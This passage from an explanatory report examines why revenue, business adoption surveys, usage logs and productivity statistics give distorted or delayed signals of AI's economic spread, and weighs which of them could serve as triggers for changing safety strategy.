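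Employers can also inflate AI revenue by setting targets for how much their staff use AI. To meet the targets, staff may give an agent pointless tasks or run it several times when once would do. The developer's accounts don't distinguish this revenue from revenue for useful work, but it lasts only until the employer compares the bill with the results.

Dependence on a few customers adds another risk. Two unnamed buyers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million apiece. According to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the two largest customers had once accounted for about $1.2 billion of a $4 billion run rate. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools, but nobody has confirmed this. Both tools also offer models from Anthropic's competitors, so they could quickly move a lot of spending.

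Revenue from large customers is especially misleading when those customers are start-ups funded by investors. Imagine a coding start-up that raises $100 million, spends $60 million of it on an AI model and collects $20 million from its own users. The model's developer reports $60 million in revenue, but the start-up's users have covered only a third of that. The rest comes from investors who expect the start-up to grow. If many AI companies sell to customers like this, their revenue partly reflects investors' enthusiasm for AI.

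### Following the money between Amazon and Anthropic

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer, which then uses the money to buy from the supplier. The relationship between Amazon and Anthropic is one of the best documented:

1. Amazon invested $18 billion in Anthropic.
2. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through April 2036.
3. AWS sells access to Claude, keeps a share of what customers pay and sends the rest to Anthropic.
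4. When Anthropic sold shares to other investors at a higher price, Amazon raised the value of its own stake. AllMind quotes an Amazon filing that puts the increase at about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter Amazon recorded more income from its investment in Anthropic than it earned from advertising. Google similarly invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing and sells its models.

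Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic doesn't count as Anthropic's revenue, but it becomes revenue for AWS when Anthropic spends it there. This directly distorts AWS's sales, which can make demand for AI look strong even though Amazon supplied some of the money. Anthropic's own revenue would be circular only to the extent that Amazon, or a company it funds, buys Claude.

Even for AWS, Amazon's $18 billion would cover only about 16% of the promised $110 billion, and the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Rijo also reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore spent less than $10 billion more than it had earned, which is small compared with its sales. That may change as its commitments come due, because it owes much of the money even if its customers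 buy little, and these fixed obligations could make a crash worse.

Anthropic's funding, AWS's growth and Amazon's profits are also too closely connected to count as three independent signs of an AI boom.

### AI use that brings in no revenue

Free use is the simplest way for revenue to understate what AI is doing. A developer might earn nothing when millions of people ask a free chatbot for help with their tax forms. If a company improves its free version enough, some subscribers may cancel, and revenue will fall while use rises.

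Open-weight models create a similar gap. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so a business can use one on its own computers and pay only for hardware and electricity. If customers switch from Claude to a free Chinese model that is nearly as good, frontier revenue drops even though capable AI has become easier to get. This is a serious flaw in using revenue as a safety trigger, because a developer can cut off someone who misuses a model on the developer's servers but not someone who has downloaded the files.

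Revenue figures leave out internal use, which is their most important omission because a developer may never sell its most capable model. Anthropic earns no revenue when its own staff have Claude write code or run experiments. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Figures from Sacra, a company that researches private firms, imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. On these figures, nearly three quarters of Anthropic's computing spending went to other things, such as training, experiments and internal use.

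### Figures to compare with revenue

Readers can check each distortion against another figure, such as operating profit or retention, if the company publishes it. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including partners' fees. Retention is the share of customers, or of their spending, that a company keeps from one year to the next.

| Distortion | Likely mistake | Figure that would expose it |
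|---|---|---|
| Falling prices | Missed alarm | Tokens processed, cost per success |
| A move to dearer models | False alarm | Tasks completed |
| A switch from net to gross counting | False alarm | Operating profit |
| Subscriptions sold below cost | False alarm | Margin on subscriptions alone |
| Staff targets for AI use | False alarm | Retention after customers review their budgets |
| Large customers living on investment | False alarm | Revenue without them, and their own margins |
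| Circular deals | False alarm | Sales to customers with no financial tie to the seller |
| Free use | Missed alarm | Tokens processed for free users |
| Open-weight models | Missed alarm | Tokens processed outside the developer |
| Internal use | Missed alarm | Computing costs by purpose |

Token counts are the closest measure of how much AI people use, but targets for staff to use AI and long chains of reasoning inflate them too. Another measure is how much work the world's chips could do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This estimate includes free and internal use and doesn't depend on prices, but some of the chips may be idle or used for something else.

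Margins can be misleading too. Anthropic counts its partners' fees as sales and marketing expenses, so they don't reduce the margin between its revenue and the cost of running its models. Margins can also fall for reasons unrelated to subsidies. According to Sacra, the amount Anthropic earned per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

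Retention is probably the best test of whether customers find AI worth the money. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, less than three months' revenue at May's run rate. But the businesses that signed up during Anthropic's surge in spring 2026 won't have a full-year retention rate until spring 2027.

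## Why do surveys disagree about how many businesses use AI?

Revenue is a poor guide to how many businesses use AI, because a few large customers can supply much of it. Surveys count businesses or workers directly, but recent results range from a quarter of US firms to nearly nine in ten organizations worldwide. Most of these figures are probably about right for what they count, but they differ because researchers count different things as adoption.

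An adoption rate is the share of firms or workers that use AI at all. Intensity of use is how much of their work they do with it.

### The main measures

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses about AI every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers, and the share reporting AI use reached 25% in the latest round. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices, instead checks which of its customers bought AI products. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which respondents describe the organizations they work for.

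Other researchers ask workers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked Americans the same question every quarter since August 2024, and *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) gives their latest results. For Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analyzes face-to-face interviews from 2024. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys enterprises instead. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives.

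| Measure | Latest result | Period | Unit counted | What counts as use | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 25.0% | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | US firms with employees | Use "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | 1.2 million firms, 200,000 per round |
| Eurostat | 20% | 2025 | EU enterprises with at least 10 workers | Use of any AI technology on a list | EU enterprises |
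| Ramp AI Index | 55.9% | September 2026 | US firms | Any payment for AI that month (no question asked) | Over 85,000 Ramp customers |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 | Respondents, on behalf of their organizations | Regular use in at least one business function | 1,719 people in 97 countries |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | 40.5% | Third quarter of 2026 | US workers | Use of generative AI for their job | US households |
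| European workers (Henseke) | 12% | 2024 | Workers | Use of generative AI for their job | About 36,600 people in 35 countries |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | November 2025–January 2026 | Firms | The firm currently uses AI | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries |

The worker surveys cover only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), while some of the business surveys also include older kinds of AI.

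### Where the differences come from

Surveys find lower AI use when they count every firm equally than when they weight firms by employment, because large firms are the most likely to use AI but are a small share of all firms. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses Census answers from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI when counted equally and 32% when weighted by employment.

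At about the same time, an Atlanta Fed survey of executives produced an employment-weighted rate of 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the Census figure of 18% and this 78% to differences in the samples and the units counted. But reweighting the Census answers closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points, so differences in the questions and in who answers them probably matter more than Allen suggests.

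Reported AI use is higher when the question covers a longer period. In November 2025, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their job, 35% had done so in the past week and 12% had used it daily. Adoption figures based on payment data also depend on the period counted. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, so its adoption figure includes businesses that have since cancelled. A separate count covers businesses that are paying now.

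Executives and ordinary workers also know different things. Around one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Business surveys may miss staff who use a chatbot without permission, while worker surveys can pick them up. Executives may also feel pressure to say their company is using AI to become more efficient, which would raise the adoption they report.

Census respondents seem to miss much of their workers' AI use. Bonney and colleagues found that firms where workers used generative AI employed 41% of the workforce. In the worker survey, 41% of workers said they used it themselves. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses AI, which is very unlikely. Either many employers don't know that their staff use AI, or workers overstate their use.

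Ramp's figures have errors in both directions. Its customers are not a random sample of US businesses, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) introduces the result as more than half of "all businesses". A payment also doesn't prove that anyone used the product. The same article notes that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers the rate. Since Ramp's rate is still more than twice the Census rate, its unusual customers probably raise it more than the missed use lowers it.

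McKinsey's high figure is easier to explain, because 36% of its respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and a large organization counts as using AI if just one department uses it regularly. When McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) asked whether AI was scaling across the whole enterprise, only 44% of respondents said it was.

### Ten firms, three adoption rates

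In this invented example, ten firms employ 1,000 people.

| Firm | Workers at each | What the firm uses AI for | Workers using AI at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Making the product it sells | 90 |
| B | 200 | Making the product it sells | 40 |
| C, D, E and F | 25 | Emails and accounts | 5 |
| G, H, I and J | 25 | Nothing | 0 |

If a survey asks whether firms use AI to produce goods or services, only A and B say yes, and the adoption rate is 20%. If it asks about use in any business function, C, D, E and F also say yes, and the rate is 60%. Those six firms employ 900 of the 1,000 workers, so weighting the same answers by employment gives 90%. Only 150 workers, or 15%, use AI themselves.

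Now suppose each of these 150 people goes from one hour of AI use a week to ten. Total use rises from 150 hours to 1,500, but every rate stays the same.

### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It wanted to exclude minor uses such as drafting emails, but some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no and then, in interviews, described using AI for hiring or accounting. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, quoted these findings in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

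In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions". According to the think tank EIG, the national rate was 10% in September under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one. The rate rose proportionally more between those two months than in the whole previous year, when it grew by 68%. The effect varied a lot by industry. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing.

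A trigger set at 15% would have gone off that month. If the old rate had kept growing at 68% a year, it would not have reached 15% until about July 2026, so the trigger would have gone off seven or eight months early. Kharazian supported the new wording, but a Census economist told him that it meant restarting the series from scratch.

The old series could also be falsely reassuring. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data showing an apparent fall in AI use at large companies, from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. Under the new question, use at companies with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Anyone who took the earlier dip as a sign that AI was losing momentum would have become less concerned shortly before Anthropic's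 revenue surged.

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order on the government's vocabulary. Its survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The national rate was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it. The rate had moved by more than a percentage point between earlier rounds, so any effect of the new name is too small to separate from noise.

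### What executives report about AI's effects

Yotzov and colleagues worked with teams at three central banks and Macquarie University to ask executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about the use and effects of AI. An average of 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text, then to create visual content and process data. Larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use it, and older firms were less likely. 75% of executives expected their firms to use it within three years.

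More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours. More than 90% reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on labor productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee.

The Census Bureau got a similar answer about jobs from a very different sample. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in a survey ending in February 2026, 95.7% of firms saw no change in total employment from AI over six months. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the figure was 94.6%, so effects on employment had not become more common as AI spread.

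The executives expected larger effects in the next three years:

| Forecast for the next three years | Change at their own firms |
|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +1.4% |
| Productivity, US executives only | +2.25% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment, according to executives | −0.7% |
| Employment, according to US employees | +0.5% |

The forecast loss of employment equals about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. But a 1.4% productivity gain over three years is less than half a percent a year, far below the explosive growth that some people in AI safety consider possible.

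These answers are good evidence that AI had not transformed most firms by early 2026, but weaker evidence about the future. Executives know their own businesses well, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve. The interviews also ended in January 2026, before most of that year's surge in spending on AI. Some executives who reported "no effect" may have missed a small one, since a 1% productivity gain is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales.

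### What usage logs add

AI companies can see how much their customers use a product without asking them. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organizations buy and manage centrally. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

The number of tokens the model produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that already had the product in June 2025. If use was 100 units at the start, it was 700 at the end, and those existing customers accounted for 400 of them. Half of the increase of 600 therefore came from organizations that a survey would already have counted as adopters.

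Growth also sped up in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. If the cause were organizations learning to use the product, growth should have sped up first among older customers. A change that reached everyone at once, such as better models, is a more likely cause. Coding agents can't explain much of the speedup, because ordinary ChatGPT use produced most of the tokens.

In the logs, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organization, while executives sent fewer than average. The 1.5 hours a week that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to how much their staff use AI. Use also extended beyond programmers. At the average organization, engineers and technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users six months after adoption, and more than half of all users did some documentation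 or technical writing.

But these records cover one product from one company. They leave out personal accounts, other subscription plans and software that connects directly to OpenAI's models. If a customer moves its work to Claude, the records show a decline even if the customer is using more AI than before. Public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were also larger, with a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at those that didn't.

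Surveys and chat records also differ on what people use AI for. Brown describes a comparison in which four sources, the survey by Bick and his colleagues and chat records from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, differed sharply. Chat records don't normally include a person's occupation, so many different jobs end up in a few generic categories. ChatGPT Enterprise records do include some job titles, but not for every user.

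### Could any of these measures be a trigger?

The Census rate has some qualities of a good trigger. It is easy to understand, and the bureau publishes it quickly. Results for the two weeks ending October 4, 2026 came out on October 22. The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and so far their answers have been accurate. Answers from the winter of 2025–26 implied a rate of 22% by summer, and the rate at the end of June was 21.7%.

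The share of businesses using AI would probably rise whether danger was near or far, which limits its value as a signal. A shop that starts drafting emails with a chatbot raises the rate as much as an engineering firm that gives most of its design work to AI agents. The rate also doesn't change when firms that already use AI start using much more. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put overall use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, with no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion.

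The adoption measures don't reliably move together, either. Between July and early October 2026, the Census rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6%. Ramp's rate barely changed, from 56% in July to 55.9% in September. The share of workers using generative AI fell from 45.2% in the second quarter to 40.5% in the third, and Brown found no explanation for the drop. Someone with a trigger based on adoption would have seen it rise, stay flat or fall, depending on which measure they had picked.

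Intensity of use is more informative than the adoption rate because it can keep rising after nearly everyone has adopted AI, and because it separates occasional use from heavy use. Ramp has moved its own index toward measuring intensity. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the top 1% of firms spend $7,449 per employee a month on AI, the top 10% spend $611, and the median firm spends $11.38. An adoption rate counts the median firm and a firm in the top 1% equally, though the latter spends about 650 times as much per employee.

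Measuring whether firms use AI can rank them in the opposite order from measuring how much they use it. Chatterji and colleagues found that larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. According to the trade publication TechInformed, Ramp's customers with fewer than 25 employees spend $23 per employee a month on AI, compared with $3 at those with 100 or more. The publication also describes a Ramp study of 21,559 firms, in which heavy users of AI increased their headcount by 10% in the two years after adoption, while light users showed no significant change. An adoption rate would have hidden this difference by counting heavy and light users together. Firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than other firms, however, so AI may not have caused the extra hiring.

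Some measures of intensity are too crude to be useful. Daily use of generative AI at work grew by 32% in the year to November 2025, almost the same as the 31% growth in any use. Counting days of use doesn't distinguish asking a chatbot one question from leaving an agent to work all afternoon.

A better trigger would be based on a fixed group of firms outside software, chosen in advance, and would track both their AI spending as a share of payroll and the number of tokens they use. With a fixed group, a change in Ramp's customers couldn't set off the trigger. Tracking both figures helps to separate more use from higher prices, though targets for staff to use AI could still inflate them. A funder might agree to review its plans if AI spending reached 10% of payroll among the tenth of these firms that use AI most. Ramp already publishes spending per employee by sector, but token counts would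 have to come from the firms or their suppliers.

Even this trigger would respond only to AI that customers were already using, so it would be better suited to decisions about AI's spread through the economy than to precautions against a new model's most dangerous abilities.

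## Why does AI appear so late in productivity and GDP statistics?

Firms usually have to reorganize their work before a new technology helps them much, and national statistics leave out most of what they build in the process. Even large gains from AI could therefore take years to appear in those statistics. US productivity has grown faster since 2022, but most of the evidence points to causes other than AI.

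### The productivity J-curve

Economists calculate the growth of total factor productivity by subtraction, using this equation:

output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labor's share × labor growth) + total factor productivity growth

If capital earns 40% of income and labor 60%, then 4% growth in capital and 1% growth in labor account for 2.2 percentage points of output growth. If output grows by 3%, the remaining 0.8 points are productivity growth.

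This calculation goes wrong when firms produce something that nobody counts. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this happens whenever a technology arrives with uses across the whole economy, because firms must make intangible investments to benefit from it, such as training staff and redesigning how they work. Syverson (2026) gives the example of a company that pays employees to reorganize it around AI. The accounts record their wages but no new asset, whereas they would record an office building if the employees had put one up, so measured output is too low. Later the reorganization helps to produce ordinary goods, but because nobody counted it as an input, the firm's workers and machines seem more productive than they are.

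In this invented example, a firm always has 100 units of labor and equipment, and its true productivity rises by two points a year. In years 1 to 3 it uses some of its output to build new processes. Each unit used this way acts like an extra 0.2 units of equipment in every later year.

| Year | True productivity | Total output | Used for new processes | Counted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
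| 1 | 102 | 102.0 | 5 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 105.0 | 10 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 106 | 109.2 | 5 | 104.2 |
| 4 | 108 | 112.3 | 0 | 112.3 |
| 5 | 110 | 114.4 | 0 | 114.4 |

In year 2, for instance, the processes built in year 1 add one unit of input, so the firm produces about 105 units (101 × 1.04). It uses 10 to build more new processes, and statisticians count only the other 95. Counted inputs stay at 100, so measured productivity rises and falls with counted output. Measured productivity falls by 5% over the first two years and then rises by 18% over the next two, although true productivity rises by about 2% every year. Someone using measured productivity as a trigger for changing safety strategy would be falsely reassured in year 2 and falsely alarmed in year 4.

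For a whole economy, the error in any year is roughly:

true growth − measured growth = hidden investment per dollar of counted investment × counted investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose counted AI investment is 1% of output, and firms make $2 of hidden investment for each counted dollar. If AI investment grows by 50% a year and the stock of AI capital grows by 20%, measured productivity growth is 0.6 percentage points too low. If investment growth later slows to 10% while the stock still grows by 20%, measured productivity growth is 0.2 percentage points too high.

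Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate this hidden capital. If investors value a firm far above the cost of its visible assets, some of the difference may be the value of its trained staff and better processes. After adjusting for investments linked to computer hardware and software, they estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. But investors also pay for monopoly profits, and sometimes they overpay. In an AI bubble, this method could count investors' optimism as hidden capital.

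### Electricity and computers

American factories were slow to benefit from electricity because many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that the transition was complete only in the 1940s, about 60 years after the first public power stations opened.

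Computers followed a similar pattern. In 1987, roughly two decades into the information technology era, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom began in 1995 and lasted until 2004, with growth of nearly 3% a year.

ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026, so by either precedent it would be normal for the statistics to show little effect so far. They would also show little effect if AI were a disappointment, a possibility that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors acknowledge. A lack of productivity growth is about as likely whether AI's benefits are delayed or disappointing (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it should barely change anyone's mind.

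### How national accounts miss AI

Headline figures come out fairly quickly. The US government publishes a first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends, revises it in each of the next two months, and later revises whole years. Productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 came out on November 5, five weeks after the quarter ended. Detailed figures take much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025 on November 20, 2026. If AI started to raise an industry's productivity in January 2025, the public had to wait almost 23 months to see it in that report.

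Data revisions can change measured productivity by as much as the AI effect people are looking for. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In a workforce of about 160 million, 403,000 fewer jobs would raise measured output per worker by 0.25% if output stayed the same. That increase is about an eighth of a normal year's productivity growth, and it would come from the revision rather than from AI.

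Imported chips largely cancel out of GDP, which measures domestic production. If a US company installs $10 billion of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion and GDP doesn't change. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) combines US spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers since 2025, and finds that it contributed meaningfully to growth, but that imports offset much of it in quarters when they rose sharply. A country can therefore greatly expand its AI computing without a matching rise in GDP.

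Businesses also buy most AI as an intermediate input, meaning they use it to make something else. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract and replaces $100 of outside research with $100 of AI. GDP includes $1,000 either way, and that already covers the $100 paid to the AI company, so adding AI revenue to GDP would count it twice. If the AI improves the firm's work, the gain appears in the legal industry's figures, where it is hard to trace back to AI.

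Statisticians can also mismeasure output when prices or quality change. They usually calculate a service industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If AI lets an accountant prepare the same tax returns for $250 each instead of $500, revenue halves. Measured output stays the same if the index records the price cut, but halves if the index misses it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that software prices had risen, perhaps partly because companies had added AI features. If the index treats the whole increase as inflation, measured output leaves out the improvement in the software.

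Free services are largely missing from GDP, as they are from revenue. If a family replaces a paid tax adviser with a free chatbot, GDP falls. Syverson's 2017 research found that such omissions were too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth since the mid-2000s, but it predates free chatbots.

When model training shows up in GDP depends on whether statisticians count the model as an investment. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of domestic computing to train a model. If statisticians treat the model as an asset, investment and GDP rise by $1 billion. If they treat the computing as an ordinary business cost, the cloud company's output rises by $1 billion, the developer's contribution falls by the same amount, and GDP stays the same until the model earns money. International guidelines agreed in 2025 class AI systems as software, which counts as investment, but countries still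 have to adopt the guidelines. Even then, statisticians generally value software that a company makes for itself at cost, so a model that cost $1 billion and will earn $20 billion enters the accounts at $1 billion.

### Evidence from factories and large companies

The best direct evidence of a J-curve from AI comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed manufacturers with the Census Bureau about 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44% for plants whose decision to adopt depended on having staff with AI skills, but plants that were already well prepared probably lost much less.

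Early adopters that survived grew faster later on. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. The survivors may have been better-run plants to begin with.

These early losses were largely real and didn't come only from uncounted investment, so better statistics would not remove the dip. Plants using AI built up stocks of half-finished goods and bought more robots. Older plants abandoned management routines that had worked well, which explained about half of their productivity loss. The study covers a period before ChatGPT, when factories mostly used AI for prediction, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to chatbots and coding agents, which need no new machinery.

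Large listed companies show a similar pattern in profits. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026; first released in July, updated in November) used a language model to grade how deeply each company had adopted AI, based on its annual reports from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business and another 10% used it in production. The table compares adopters' net profit margins with those of companies that reported no adoption, after allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

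| Stage of adoption | All companies | Outside technology | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.1 points | −1.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Pilot projects | −1.7 points | −2.7 points | +2.7 points |
| Use in production | +2.8 points | +2.4 points | +4.3 points |
| Deep integration | +5.7 points | +12.6 points | +5.0 points |

Across all companies, only the result for deep integration was statistically significant. The dip appears only outside technology, where the large gain at the end is based on just 19 cases. The technology group includes chipmakers and cloud companies, which may have earned their extra profits by selling AI to others. Profitable companies can also better afford to adopt AI. Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. Higher profits without higher revenue per employee could come from lower costs, but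 they are weak evidence that companies are producing more with the same staff.

### Does AI explain the US productivity pickup?

US labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson. Some economists think AI is now part of the reason. In a February 2026 newspaper article described by Fortune, Brynjolfsson argued that the AI productivity takeoff was finally visible. He cited the downward revision to job numbers, which implies more output per worker if total output was unchanged. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas also saw signs of gains from AI in newly revised figures.

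The main problem with this reading is timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several months after the pickup began, and few businesses used generative AI for some time after that. Syverson points out that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the start of the pickup better.

Productivity growth has not risen further as businesses used more AI, which it should have done if AI had since taken over as the cause. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the same as the average since 2022, even though AI use grew very quickly that year. The higher figure in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. If both figures are right,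 the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6% at an annual rate. AI may still be replacing a pandemic effect that would otherwise have faded, but nobody can tell from the total.

Productivity should also have improved more in industries that use more AI. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. The increase was larger in sectors with more AI, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The relationship was more than twice as strong without retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern is risky. Soto and colleagues found faster growth in the sectors most exposed to AI, but their lead over other sectors had not clearly widened.

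The strongest evidence for an effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010. The sector has only 1.8% of US jobs, but if it produces about 5.5% of output, the extra six percentage points would add about a third of a percentage point to national productivity growth. Some of that probably comes from selling AI, since a data center produces a lot with very few workers. One good year is also weak evidence in a sector that often grows quickly.

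Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve concluded that AI's effect on national productivity had been small and that most of the pickup came from earlier causes. Their paper appeared in November 2026, but they had finished most of the analysis in June, and Anthropic's revenue and business adoption of AI both rose considerably in between. Their point about timing doesn't depend on recent data, but their estimate of AI's current effect may already be out of date. They also expect AI to bring large and lasting productivity gains later.

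Company surveys give similar evidence. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on productivity. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) did report gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. AI has probably raised productivity in parts of the information sector, but the national figures are poor evidence that it has done so across the economy.

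### Forecasts of the eventual gain

The economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published forecasts in 2024 that differ by a factor of ten, although they used the same formula:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labor's share of the value produced

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their assumptions side by side.

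| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gap comes from differences in four assumptions. Aghion and Bunel's numbers are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as high as Acemoglu's, and multiplying these ratios gives about ten. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks worth automating now looks too low, because AI has since become much cheaper.

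Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 for three scenarios up to 2030, with total gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. How soon anyone could detect gains like these depends on how much productivity growth varies for other reasons. Suppose it typically varies by about one percentage point from year to year. For AI's effect to be twice as large as the uncertainty in the average, the number of years needed is:

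years = (2 × 1 point ÷ yearly gain from AI)²

| Forecast | Yearly gain | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | about 800 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 points | about 280 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 points | about 15 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | about 9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 points | about 1 |

If Acemoglu is right, nobody will ever find AI's effect in the national total. Only something close to the extreme scenario would show up soon enough to be a useful trigger for changing safety strategy, and the J-curve could delay even that.

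The formula also can't produce explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task at no cost, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a one-time gain of 57%. The formula leaves out new kinds of work and faster research, including research on AI itself, so these forecasts are little evidence against the view that AI will transform science.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) defined a singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make the economy grow faster and faster. He tested for this explosive growth by asking what the data should look like if a singularity were close.

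| Expected if a singularity is near | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | No |
| Capital grows quickly relative to output | No |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Yes, but slowly |
| Information's share of all capital rises toward 100% | Yes, but slowly |

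According to the summary in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, four of the six tests failed, and the other two implied that growth would take a century or more to pass 20% a year.

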